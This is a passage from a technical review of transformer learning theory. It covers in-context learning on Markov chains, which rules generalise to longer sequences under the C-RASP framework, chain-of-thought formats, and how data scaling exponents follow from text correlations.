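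The lower threshold depends on which forms first, the circuit that memorises the chains or the induction head. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorising by telling the network which chain it was reading raised it tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect the network's capacity, since in a simplified model it depended mainly on the size of the task vector and the depth of the feed-forward layer that decodes that vector.

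An induction head forms abruptly because each of its two parts is almost useless without the other. Gibson and colleagues found two weak biases in the data that start the process. For instance, a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to its previous state, which nudges the first layer towards attending to the previous position. Once both parts are strong enough, the loss drops sharply.

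The variety of the Markov chains used in training matters more than their number. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on a single chain with 30 states, but shuffled the labels of the states for every sequence. These transformers estimated the probabilities of new chains about as well as transformers trained on a new chain every time. Small networks, with vectors of 32 numbers or fewer, failed to learn a method that works on new chains, even when trained on many chains.

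### Fit against complexity

The order of events in the middle range is odd at first sight. Memorising gives the lowest loss on the training chains, so it is unclear why a network would generalise first and only later give it up. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat the network as a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a generalising predictor, with weights that change during training:

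$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{memorising})}{\Pr(\text{generalising})}=\gamma N^{1-a}\,\Delta L-\Delta C.$$

$N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training sources, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex it is. To estimate complexity, the researchers compress the code and data that each predictor needs and raise the compressed size to a power. They fit three numbers to the networks' behaviour: this power, $\gamma$ and $a$.

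Early in training, $N$ is small and the simpler, generalising predictor wins. As evidence accumulates, the first term grows and memorising takes over. More training sources make the memorising predictor more complex, because it has to store them all, and this delays the switch. Setting the right side to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

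If $a$ were one half, for instance, doubling $\Delta C$ would make the switch take four times as long.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns of coloured balls, linear regression and a classification task. It predicted the transformers' outputs closely, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. It also correctly predicted that the time until the switch would grow faster than linearly with the number of sources. Wider networks had a smaller fitted penalty for complexity and memorised sooner.

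The formula uses only three fitted numbers for many outputs, but it chooses between just two predictors, both supplied by the researchers. They also describe how they link compressed size to complexity inside a transformer as a crucial limitation. The race between circuits is another problem. In Gibson and colleagues' experiment, slowing the formation of one circuit moved the threshold, even though this doesn't change the fit or complexity of the finished predictors. A theory of the trade-off therefore also needs to include how fast training can build each circuit.

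### Structure shared between contexts

Counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current token is enough to predict the next token only if what followed other tokens gives no further information. Feder and Urbanke built sources where what followed other tokens does help. In one family, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own eight-state chain. A predictor that uses this structure can estimate two tables of 64 probabilities instead of one table of 4,096. In another family, all 64 tokens share a preference for certain successors, so what follows one token helps predict what follows another.

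They compared transformers with an ideal predictor that is given the family and the prior but not the probabilities of the current sequence. When the assignment of pairs to tokens was fixed, two-layer transformers predicted almost as well as the ideal predictor. In a smaller version with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, the assignment changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the source. The excess was about 0.14 bits for two-layer transformers, slightly more than for a predictor that ignored the pairs, and 0.040 bits for eight-layer transformers with more training.

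They then tested the transformers in situations for which they could work out the ideal predictor's behaviour in advance:

| Test | Ideal predictor (bits) | Transformer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token that remains after 1,024 tokens with scrambled labels | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Gain per token from using the order of earlier tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

In the first test, a random permutation of the labels destroyed the pairs. The ideal predictor still assumes that each token is a pair, so it never recovers, however long the text, and the transformer made the same lasting error. This shared error is more convincing evidence than agreement on familiar data, where any good predictor would get similar results. In another test, one or both chains changed after 256 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, the extra loss from changing both was 0.350 bits, close to twice the extra loss from changing one, as expected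 if the transformer treats the two chains separately.

The transformers also used shared preferences when a token appeared for the first time and they had no record of what followed it. In the family with shared preferences, one transformer did 0.793 bits better than a uniform guess, and in a family without them it guessed almost uniformly. All these tests used at most 64 tokens and networks of at most 26 million weights.

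### Gradient descent in the forward pass

A rival reading describes in-context learning as an optimisation algorithm that runs inside the network. The clearest case is linear regression, where the context consists of pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ and the model must predict $y$ for a new $x$. Start with the guess $w=0$ for the slope and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\epsilon$. The new slope and the prediction are

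$$w=\epsilon\sum_iy_ix_i,\qquad \hat y=w^\top x=\epsilon\sum_iy_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

An attention head without the softmax computes the same sum if its keys are the $x_i$, its values are the $y_i$ and its query is the new $x$. Further layers can compute further steps. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, the slope goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. D'Angelo and colleagues cite work by Akyürek, von Oswald and others as evidence for such circuits.

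In this example, the two readings can give the same answer. If the slope has a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the ideal Bayesian slope for these pairs is $10/(5+\sigma^2)$. One gradient step of size $1/(5+\sigma^2)$ reaches it exactly. Gradient descent is thus one way to compute the Bayesian prediction, and a network could use it to do so. Determining whether it does requires evidence about the network's internal computation.

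Other kinds of task favour inferring the pattern in stages. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) compares shallow and deep networks that are allowed to pass the same total amount of information between tokens. Its theory predicts no advantage from depth for a Gaussian prior. The paper then considers regression problems arranged in a tree, where each problem follows one path through the branches. A deep network can first find the main branch and then look for the smaller one, while a single layer has to collect all its information at once. Trained networks behaved as the theory predicted. Altering the keys in the middle layers also showed that what a network had inferred so far controlled what it looked for next. This works through function vectors, internal summaries of the current task that are much like Gibson and colleagues' task vectors.

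The gradient-descent interpretation is therefore well founded for some regression tasks, but it does not explain in-context learning in general. The circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced for Markov chains count symbols or recognise a stored chain.

### Departures from Bayesian prediction

If the training set contains a fixed list of sources, the ideal predictor for that data memorises them. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes two ways transformers depart from this ideal. With enough sources, they generalise even though memorising would give a lower loss. With a moderate number, they generalise for a while before they memorise. Some researchers have therefore called in-context learning non-Bayesian.

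Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the assumptions. The generalising predictor is ideal for the wider distribution from which the training sources came, and a preference for simplicity can make it the rational choice during training. But a suitable prior can make many kinds of behaviour look Bayesian, so the claim is informative only if researchers fix the prior in advance, as Feder and Urbanke did, or constrain it tightly.

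Correct predictions don't prove that a network holds the right posterior, because different posteriors can have the same average. A coin known to have a 0.5 chance of heads and a coin equally likely to have a 0.1 or 0.9 chance both give a 0.5 probability of heads on the next toss. Over many tosses, however, the first would land heads about half the time, and the second about 10% or 90% of the time. Aswadi and colleagues use this difference to recover a network's implied posterior by having it continue a context many times and recording the frequency of 1s in each long continuation. If the network is Bayesian, the spread of these frequencies approximates its uncertainty about the source.

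They tried this on a transformer trained on flips of coins of every bias. After a context with five 1s and 27 0s, the recovered distribution closely matched the correct posterior, which has a mean of 0.176. The two departures also appeared in the recovered distributions, so they are not artefacts of comparing predictions.

### From toy chains to large models

Both of the main mechanisms have counterparts in large language models. Researchers found induction heads in these models before studying them in Markov chains. Raj and Reddy report that function vectors also appear consistently in the middle layers of models with billions of weights, across several model families. But according to Gibson and colleagues, nobody had found the circuit that produces these vectors in such models. Their own averaging circuit is one candidate.

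The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 chains do not carry over to text, because they belong to a two-layer network with 64-dimensional vectors and ten symbols, and a text corpus has no definite number of sources. The comparison with an ideal predictor doesn't carry over either, because it requires a known family and prior. Lepage and colleagues found that the prior matters even in toy chains. Their standard transformer predicted well on chains like those in training, but its error grew considerably when the new chains had more even transition probabilities.

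Based on their tests, Feder and Urbanke expect a language model to keep making errors on text that violates the structure it learned in training, however long the prompt. They expect it to adapt slowly to a sudden change in a text, like a predictor built for a source that never changes. They also expect its predictions to stop matching Bayesian ones where the training texts are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources. They did not test these expectations on a language model.

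## Which rules training finds and whether they hold on longer sequences

A transformer trained on strings of up to 50 tokens may still predict correctly at 500 tokens, or it may fail at 60. Many rules agree on short strings and differ on long ones, so the outcome depends on which rule training found. Proofs about what transformers can compute do not settle this, because training may never find weights that implement the right rule.

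### Parity and steep minima

Researchers have built transformers by hand that compute parity, but training rarely produces one that works on long strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to the shape of the loss around the solution. When an attention head averages over 1,000 bits, every extra 1 flips the answer, so the later steps must switch between yes and no about a thousand times as the share of 1s goes from 0 to 1. A slight change in a weight moves all these switching points and makes many answers wrong. The loss therefore rises steeply around any weights that compute parity, and Hahn and Rofin found that it rises more steeply when the training strings are longer. Majority needs only one switch, at a share of one half, and its loss landscape hardly changed with length. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*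 (2026) builds on this idea by relating the difficulty of such functions to the curvature of what the feed-forward layer has to compute.

Steepness may not be the whole explanation. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar pointed out that a particular mix of data or a lucky initialisation could lead training into a steep minimum. They also discussed a case in which training is slow even though the solution is simple.

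### Two easy tasks that are hard together

At the seminar, Gail Weiss presented two artificial languages. In "copy", a string is followed by itself, as in abcabc. In "pairs", every symbol appears twice in a row, as in aabbcc. Transformers with four layers and four heads easily learned either language alone. When trained on a mixture of the two, with a first token to mark the task, they learned pairs quickly but took about eight times as long to learn copy as when they trained on it alone.

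The delay must come from how training proceeds, since the networks had enough capacity to learn both tasks in the end. A two-layer transformer can even solve a combination of the two, with strings such as aabbcc::aabbcc. Training on copying alone for a while before adding pairs also removed most of the delay.

Barcelo and colleagues guess that early training on pairs might weaken the attention heads or position vectors that copying needs, because predicting the next token in pairs requires only the current token and whether its position is odd or even. They also guess that training then explored only weights that already solved pairs, because the network's loss on pairs stayed near zero after it had learned them. Nobody had tested these guesses at the seminar, or checked whether tuning the training settings for each task would remove the delay. Copying and reversing a string interfered much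 less.

Other experiments found that the order of training matters. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), transformers had to continue number sequences that followed one of two rules, with 10% of the input hidden. Training on both rules together did not succeed within 1,200 passes through the data, but adding the second rule after the first did. Accuracy on the first rule dropped when the second was added, then recovered. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports success in all 100 training runs when a mixture of two copying tasks began at 90 to 10 and shifted gradually to equal shares.

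The effect also appears in language models. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained a model on problems written as graphs and in ordinary language. With the same amount of training, accuracy on the ordinary-language problems was 78% when the graphs came first and 38% when the two were mixed. But starting with problems written as code also gave 38%, below the 54% from ordinary language alone. The model had learned the code problems poorly, so a first stage seems to help only if the model learns it well.

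### C-RASP

To predict which rules will carry over to longer strings, researchers use C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced in *Counting Like Transformers*. A program computes a list of values at every position $i$, each of which is either a truth value or a whole number. It can do the following:

- test whether the token at a position is a particular symbol, written $Q_a(i)$ for the symbol a
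- combine truth values with "and" and "not"
- count the positions up to $i$ at which some earlier truth value holds, written $\#[j\le i]$
- add, subtract and compare counts, or choose between two counts according to a truth value

The program accepts a string if its last truth value holds at the last position. This program recognises majority, here the strings with more a's than b's:

$$\begin{aligned}A(i)&:=\#[j\le i]\;Q_a(j)\\ B(i)&:=\#[j\le i]\;Q_b(j)\\ M(i)&:=B(i)<A(i)\end{aligned}$$

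On abaab, the counts at the end are 3 and 2, so the program accepts. A transformer can run this program with heads that attend equally to all earlier positions. With a start token in front of the string, these heads output $A(i)/(i+1)$ and $B(i)/(i+1)$. The two averages have the same denominator, so comparing them gives the same result as comparing the counts.

Counts can also use the results of earlier comparisons. To check that brackets are balanced, a program counts the positions at which closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. It accepts the sequence if there are no such positions and the two totals are equal at the end.

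Parity is outside C-RASP, and strings of only 1s are enough to show why. On these strings, a symbol test gives the same answer at every position, so counting the positions up to $i$ where it holds gives either 0 or $i$. Sums and differences of these counts are therefore linear in $i$. Two straight lines cross at most once, so a comparison between them stops changing after some position. Counts of that comparison are then eventually linear too, and the same argument applies to each later line of the program. Every truth value in a C-RASP program therefore becomes constant on a long enough string of 1s, but parity changes with each added 1.

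An extended version lets programs use simple facts about position, such as whether $i$ is even or which token came just before. It can recognise strings of even length, which solves parity for strings containing only 1s, but it cannot compute parity in general because 0s can separate the 1s by any distance. Totals do not record order, so it also cannot always tell whether an a or a b came last when filler tokens follow, which rules out some overwriting tasks.

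### An idealised learner

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on tasks in C-RASP. For each $n$, the learner takes the transformers with a maximum context of $n$ tokens that give the right answer on every string of up to $n/2$ tokens, and picks one with nearly the lowest complexity. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention that depends only on the distance between tokens. If a program in the extended C-RASP solves the task, then for all large enough $n$ the chosen transformer is right on every string of up to $n$ tokens.

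The proof uses the fact that a C-RASP program translates into a transformer whose complexity stays bounded as $n$ grows. The learner therefore never has to pick a transformer much more complex than that, which leaves only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training strings are that long, so eventually only correct ones remain.

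Unlike this learner, gradient descent trains on only a tiny fraction of the roughly $2\times10^{15}$ binary strings of up to 50 symbols. It may not fit even those perfectly, and it does not search for the simplest solution. Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation tends to keep attention between distant positions small, but the rest of the measure has no such justification. The theorem also gives no estimate of how large $n$ has to be.

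Despite these differences, the predictions did well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They studied 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise), found programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer strings for the 13 languages with programs but not for the other four.

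The results on copying also matched the theory. An induction head can copy a string in which no token repeats, and transformers generalised to longer strings of this kind. Copying arbitrary strings is outside the class because all the information passed from the first half of an input to the second must fit into a few counts, which cannot describe a long random string.

Models are less certain to fail on tasks outside the class than to succeed on tasks inside it. The main theorem does not rule out success at twice the training length on a task with no program. Adding long numbers is outside the class, but in one experiment, models trained on 30-digit sums could add 60-digit numbers. In the same line of work, models trained on 15-digit sums failed at 20 digits, whether they had 50 million weights or 3 billion.

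### A test for regular languages

Deciding whether a task belongs to C-RASP used to require devising a program or a separate proof. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether any regular language belongs to the version of C-RASP without positions. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, which is the set of all the ways strings can change the state of the machine that recognises the language.

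In outline, the algorithm looks for a running counter that stays within fixed limits and gives some information about the machine's state. It uses that information to define another counter, and repeats this until the counters determine the state or no new counter adds information. The language is in C-RASP if the counters determine the state, and outside it otherwise.

Two similar languages illustrate the test. One consists of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other of strings built from ab and aabb. Let $h$ be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's.

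In the language with bbaa, $h=-1$ both after the first b, when the next symbol must be b, and after bba, when it must be a. A second counter can distinguish these two positions. It adds 1 when a b brings $h$ to $-1$ and subtracts 1 when a b brings $h$ to $-2$. Its value is 1 after the first b of bbaa and 0 everywhere else, so the language is in C-RASP.

In the language with aabb, $h=1$ both after the first a of a block, when either symbol may follow, and after aab, when only b may follow. In both places, reading b returns $h$ to 0 and ends the block. A counter whose updates depend only on the symbol and $h$ changes by the same amount at that step in both cases. If it has the same value at the end of every block, it must also have had the same value in both places, so it cannot distinguish them, and the language is outside C-RASP.

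Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained small transformers without position encodings on 125 regular languages, using 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols for each. After every symbol, the networks had to predict the state of the machine that recognizes the language. A separator token followed each symbol so that the networks couldn't get the answer directly from the latest symbol. On languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond 50 symbols, in tests of up to 500. On the other languages, it fell sharply soon after 50. The pattern was the same with ten times as much training data, and with training on strings of up to 200 symbols from a further 50 languages with deeper nesting.

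The successes show that training can find the right rule, but not that it usually does. The researchers chose each language's settings by accuracy on the longest test strings, and tried up to 1,000 random initialisations to get five networks that were perfect on short strings. The failures are more convincing, because even with the same selection, training did not succeed on any language outside the class.

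### How long the training strings must be

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, asked how long the training strings must be for a learner that sees every string up to some length and picks the simplest rule that fits. For a finite-state machine with $c$ states, strings of up to $2c-2$ symbols are enough, or 18 for a ten-state machine. They also proved bounds for some C-RASP programs with one or two levels of counting. A computable bound exists for a class of rules exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two rules in the class accept the same strings. Given such a bound, the algorithm only has to compare the two rules on all strings up to that length.

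Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no such algorithm exists for C-RASP as a whole. Their proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers (Hilbert's tenth problem). It turns each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string spells out a solution.

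Multiplication is the hard part to encode. The string for $2\times3=6$ has two x's followed by three copies of zzyZZY, so it contains three y's and six z's. The program checks that the z's outnumber the Z's by the number of x's at every y, and that there are equally many z's and Z's at every Y. These checks force every block to have the right length. If a computable bound existed, one could test all strings up to that length to decide whether the equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do in general.

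The result already holds for two levels of counting and for two-layer transformers that can average over contexts of any length. The necessary training length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. Some finite training length suffices for each rule, and for majority it is short. But no general method can compute a sufficient length from only a bound on the unknown rule's size.

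A restricted form of C-RASP can count only up to fixed thresholds, so it can check whether a string has at least five a's but not whether most of its symbols are a's. It matches transformers that use fixed precision throughout, including inside attention. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that strings exponentially long in the size of the programs are always enough to distinguish two programs of this form, and are sometimes required. For example, a program that checks for exactly a million a's needs only 20 binary digits to store the number, but no string shorter than a million symbols can distinguish it from a program that accepts nothing.

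These bounds assume that the learner sees every string. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also limit the number of examples. Their learner draws random weights until the network fits the training data, which favours rules that many settings of the weights implement, an idea related to the local learning coefficient. For fixed-precision transformers trained on $N$ random strings of up to $K$ tokens, the error on longer strings is at most proportional to

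$$\frac{1}{N\,\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)\ge C]},$$

where $s$ is the number of symbols, $\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$, and $C$ is a length by which any difference between the two networks must show up. With two symbols and $C=15$, going from $K=15$ to $K=30$ reduces the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 19,000. A few long strings can therefore be worth more than many short ones, and the paper's experiments support this. The formula for $C$ itself still gives very large values for realistic networks.

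### Chain of thought on longer problems

In principle, chain of thought lets a transformer solve every problem in P. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) that this advantage largely disappears if the model must learn the procedure from short examples. If the vocabulary is fixed and a C-RASP program generates the chain, the whole computation stays within TC0. Unless TC0 equals NC1, the idealised learner therefore cannot learn to track five cups at every length, however it writes out the steps.

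Their explanation identifies two weak points in the Turing-machine construction. The model has to find a particular place in a long text, and then find the most recent entry for that place among several. Counting does neither reliably. The proposed remedy has a part for each:

1. Signposts give every cell of the tape its own label, a token that appears in the input and again in the chain. The model can then find a cell by matching labels, without working out a position.
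2. Value changes replace plain values. If a cell goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and to 1 again, the chain records each change with its old and new value. There are two changes into 1 and one out of it, so the cell now holds 1. The model gets the current value from totals and never needs to know which entry came last.

With both changes, a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine and still generalise under the idealised learner, and its length stays proportional to the machine's running time. Longer problems need more labels, but $N/2$ labels are enough for a real model with a maximum context of $N$ tokens. During training, the numbering starts at a random label so that even short problems give the model practice with all of them.

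Kraus and colleagues tested the idea on transformers with 25 million weights, trained on problems of up to 30 or 50 steps. For parity, an ordinary chain of thought failed on longer strings, but a suitable format worked up to twice the training length. In that format, the model alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has written one more label than there are 1s, and the last label is the answer. For the five cups, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes helped further.

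They also tried the formats on three pretrained models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, without further training. Example solutions with numbered steps generally improved accuracy on longer problems. When the models had to give the final value of a variable in a piece of code, comments recording each change also helped. Such comments contain some of what the model would otherwise have to work out, so some of this gain may have little to do with C-RASP. It is also unclear what the cells and their values would be for many everyday problems.

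### Optimisers, mixtures and ordinary language

The idealised learner minimises a fixed measure of complexity, but the optimisers that train language models may not minimise any fixed measure. Most are versions of Adam, which scales each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradients. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studied Adam on classifiers with $L$ layers and no nonlinear steps, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. If the learning rate changes with time as $t^\alpha$ and $\alpha>\frac1L-\frac12$, the solution Adam approaches depends on the initial weights, and no convex measure of the weights, apart from a constant, describes that solution across all datasets and starting points. With four layers, this condition includes a constant learning rate. But earlier work had found that Adam favours solutions whose largest weight is small when the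 learning rate decays fast enough.

These networks are far simpler than transformers, and the analysis leaves out weight decay, which the C-RASP experiments used. The result removes one easy justification for the idealised model but doesn't refute it.

Whether tasks have C-RASP programs also cannot explain interference between them, such as why one mixture of tasks takes eight times as long to learn as another. If two tasks each have a program, so does their mixture, because a longer program can read the first token and use the result for the task it indicates. The Dagstuhl group left open which tasks interfere, and whether the functions that transformers can learn are closed under operations such as union.

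Pretrained models are also harder to study because their training data may already contain a task in many forms. Yang, Veseli and colleagues left them out for this reason, and because results depend on the wording of the prompt. *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) applies C-RASP to pretrained models, using retrieval and copying tasks. The theory guarantees generalisation to longer sequences for finding what followed the first occurrence of a repeated token, but not the last. These tasks have exact rules, but nobody can write down the rule for summarising a contract, so researchers have no program to look for and no exact definition of a correct answer when the contract is ten times as long.

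## How prediction error falls with more training text

Nobody can write down the rule behind ordinary text, but researchers can measure how the loss falls as a model trains on more of it. Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that the loss of neural networks falls roughly as a power of the amount of data. Teams at OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 found the same for large language models. The DeepMind team, which named its main model Chinchilla, fitted the formula

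$$\mathcal L(N,P)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}}+\frac{B}{P^{\alpha_D}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $P$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give the data exponent $\alpha_D$ as 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in a later re-analysis. Ten times as much text removes 48% of the last term if the exponent is 0.28, and 57% if it is 0.37.

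Developers use such fits to divide a budget between larger models and more text, but a fit doesn't explain why the exponent has its value. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among ten important open directions for a theory of deep learning. Cagnetta and colleagues try to predict the data exponent from two statistics of the training text.

### How much context a dataset makes usable

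A distant token can help a model only if the training text contains enough evidence that the token matters. For two tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$ at distance $n$, the covariance

$$C_{\mu\nu}(n)=\Pr(x_i=\mu,\;x_{i+n}=\nu)-\Pr(x_i=\mu)\Pr(x_{i+n}=\nu)$$

measures how much more often they occur at that distance than chance would predict. Suppose chance predicts one occurrence per 1,000 positions and the true rate is 1.1. In $P$ positions, the surplus is $0.0001P$, while the count varies at random by about $\sqrt{0.001P}$. The surplus matches the noise at $P=100{,}000$. If the surplus were ten times smaller, it would take 10 million positions, a hundred times as many.

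The same argument works for the whole vocabulary. The largest singular value of the table $C(n)$, written $\|C(n)\|$, is the strength of its strongest pattern, and sampling noise adds an error proportional to $1/\sqrt P$. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the strength falls with distance as $n^{-\beta}$. The text needed to detect a pattern at distance $n$ is then

$$P^*_n\propto\frac{1}{\|C(n)\|^2}\propto n^{2\beta},$$

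and $P$ tokens of training text make a context of $n^*(P)\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$ tokens usable.

### From usable context to loss

The loss after $n$ tokens is the loss without context plus the change that each further token brings:

$$\mathcal L_n=\mathcal L_0+\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\mathcal L_k-\mathcal L_{k-1}).$$

Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the $k$th token does not change the prediction error while $P$ is below $P^*_k$, and changes it by the full amount available to an ideal predictor, $H_k-H_{k-1}$, when $P is well above that threshold. If the switch were immediate, only the terms up to $n^*(P)$ would contribute, and they would sum to $H_{n^*(P)}$. The model would then predict about as well as an ideal predictor that sees only the last $n^*(P)$ tokens.

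The second statistic is how fast $H_n$ approaches the entropy rate. Following Hilberg's hypothesis, Cagnetta and colleagues take $H_n-H_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma}$. Substituting the usable context gives

$$\mathcal L(P)-H_\infty\;\propto\;n^*(P)^{-\gamma}\;\propto\;P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

In practice the switch is gradual. If the error in using a token shrinks as $P^{-\delta}$ past the threshold, the full calculation gives a data exponent equal to the smaller of $\delta$ and $\gamma/(2\beta)$. When $\delta$ is larger, the model quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect, so the exponent depends only on the text. Otherwise, poor use of nearby tokens determines the exponent. The formula also requires the model's maximum context to be much longer than $n^*(P)$.

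### Measurements on two corpora

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They found $\beta$ by counting pairs of tokens. They estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models at short contexts, where more training text barely lowered the loss any further. Transformers of different designs, Mamba and an n-gram model had matching losses at these context lengths.

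The researchers then trained separate transformers on different amounts of text. They trained each transformer for several passes over its text, and tuned the transformer's size and settings so that only the amount of text limited the loss.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
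| Exponent fitted to the first eight points of the learning curve (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Extra text needed for ten times the usable context | 58 times | 76 times |
| Cut in reducible loss from ten times the text | 35% | 28% |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text makes the usable context only 3.7 times longer, and halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much text.

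A stricter test compares the learning curves for different context lengths $n$. If the theory is right, they all have the same shape and differ only in scale. On TinyStories, for example, the curve for 40 tokens of context should match the curve for 4 tokens with its amounts of text multiplied by 58 and its losses by 0.47. On both corpora, the rescaled curves fell close to a single curve. Moving $\beta$ outside its error range made the match visibly worse.

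The one exception was LLaMA-style transformers on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.7. A $\beta$ of 0.65 would give an exponent of 0.25, yet these networks' overall learning curve still fitted an exponent of 0.185. No single $\beta$ explains both results, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave the discrepancy unexplained.

The agreement is impressive because nothing in the formula was fitted to the learning curves, but some of the inputs are weak. The WikiText value of $\gamma$ comes from only three context lengths. The value of $\beta$ comes from six distances up to 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations decay at a different rate. Its error bar is wide enough that any fitted exponent between 0.116 and 0.166 would have counted as agreement. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent also falls as the fit includes more text. With twelve points, the interval is 0.149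 to 0.175, which barely touches the predicted range.

### Where the derivation could fail

The theory assumes that models learn quickly within the usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories with contexts of up to 12 tokens, using only amounts of text at least ten times the threshold. In every case, the remaining error fell faster than $P^{-0.185}$, as the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and n-gram models, which need far more examples as contexts get longer.

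Pair correlations may also be a poor guide to what a model can use. In noisy parity, for example, the context would look useless if we only counted pairs. An induction head that formed on nearby repetitions may also work on distant ones, so a model may not need separate evidence for each distance. On the random hierarchy model, convolutional networks learn faster than pair correlations would allow, so Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that some undiscovered architecture might have a better exponent on text.

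The tests cover usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. Scheibner and colleagues found that correlations between characters in web text hardly weaken across thousands of characters. If correlations between tokens behave the same way, $\beta$ is much smaller at long range, and the exponent measured on short contexts won't apply to long ones.

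There is better evidence that $H_n$ continues to follow a power law. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much each additional token of context helped two pretrained models, beyond what they gained from the same words in scrambled order. Across ten corpora from six language families, the benefit fell roughly as one over the distance, out to nearly 1,000 tokens. When the benefit was measured in log-probability, the average exponent was 1.18. If the total benefit of context fell at that rate, $H_n$ would approach its limit as $n^{-0.18}$, which is slower than Cagnetta and colleagues found on either corpus. But the exponents are not directly comparable, because Barenholtz subtracts what a model gains from vocabulary and topic alone.

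It is less clear why $H_n$ should follow a power law. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives one from grammars with random rules, in which a reader's uncertainty about the grammar shrinks slowly as the text goes on. The theory fits most measured curves well, but for Qwen and Llama models the loss fell faster than a power law at first and was still falling at long contexts, where the theory predicts it levels off.

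Another problem is that Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the loss itself on logarithmic axes, which amounts to setting the irreducible loss $H_\infty$ to zero. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn that leaving out this constant can make an exponent look less than half its true size. For example, their own fit to the Chinchilla data has $E=1.82$, $B=2{,}144$ and $\alpha_D=0.367$, so a model of unlimited size would have a loss of 2.27 nats after 10 billion tokens and 2.01 after 100 billion. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through those two losses has a slope of only 0.053, far below $\alpha_D$.

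Both $\gamma$ and the fitted learning curves omit the constant, so the errors may partly cancel. But the 35% for TinyStories then describes the fall in the whole loss over the tested range, and the reducible part may have fallen faster. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the power-law form may result from fits with too little freedom.

Finally, the derivation covers only the amount of text. It says nothing about $\alpha_N$, or about how the loss falls with computing power.

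### Rare skills and rare facts

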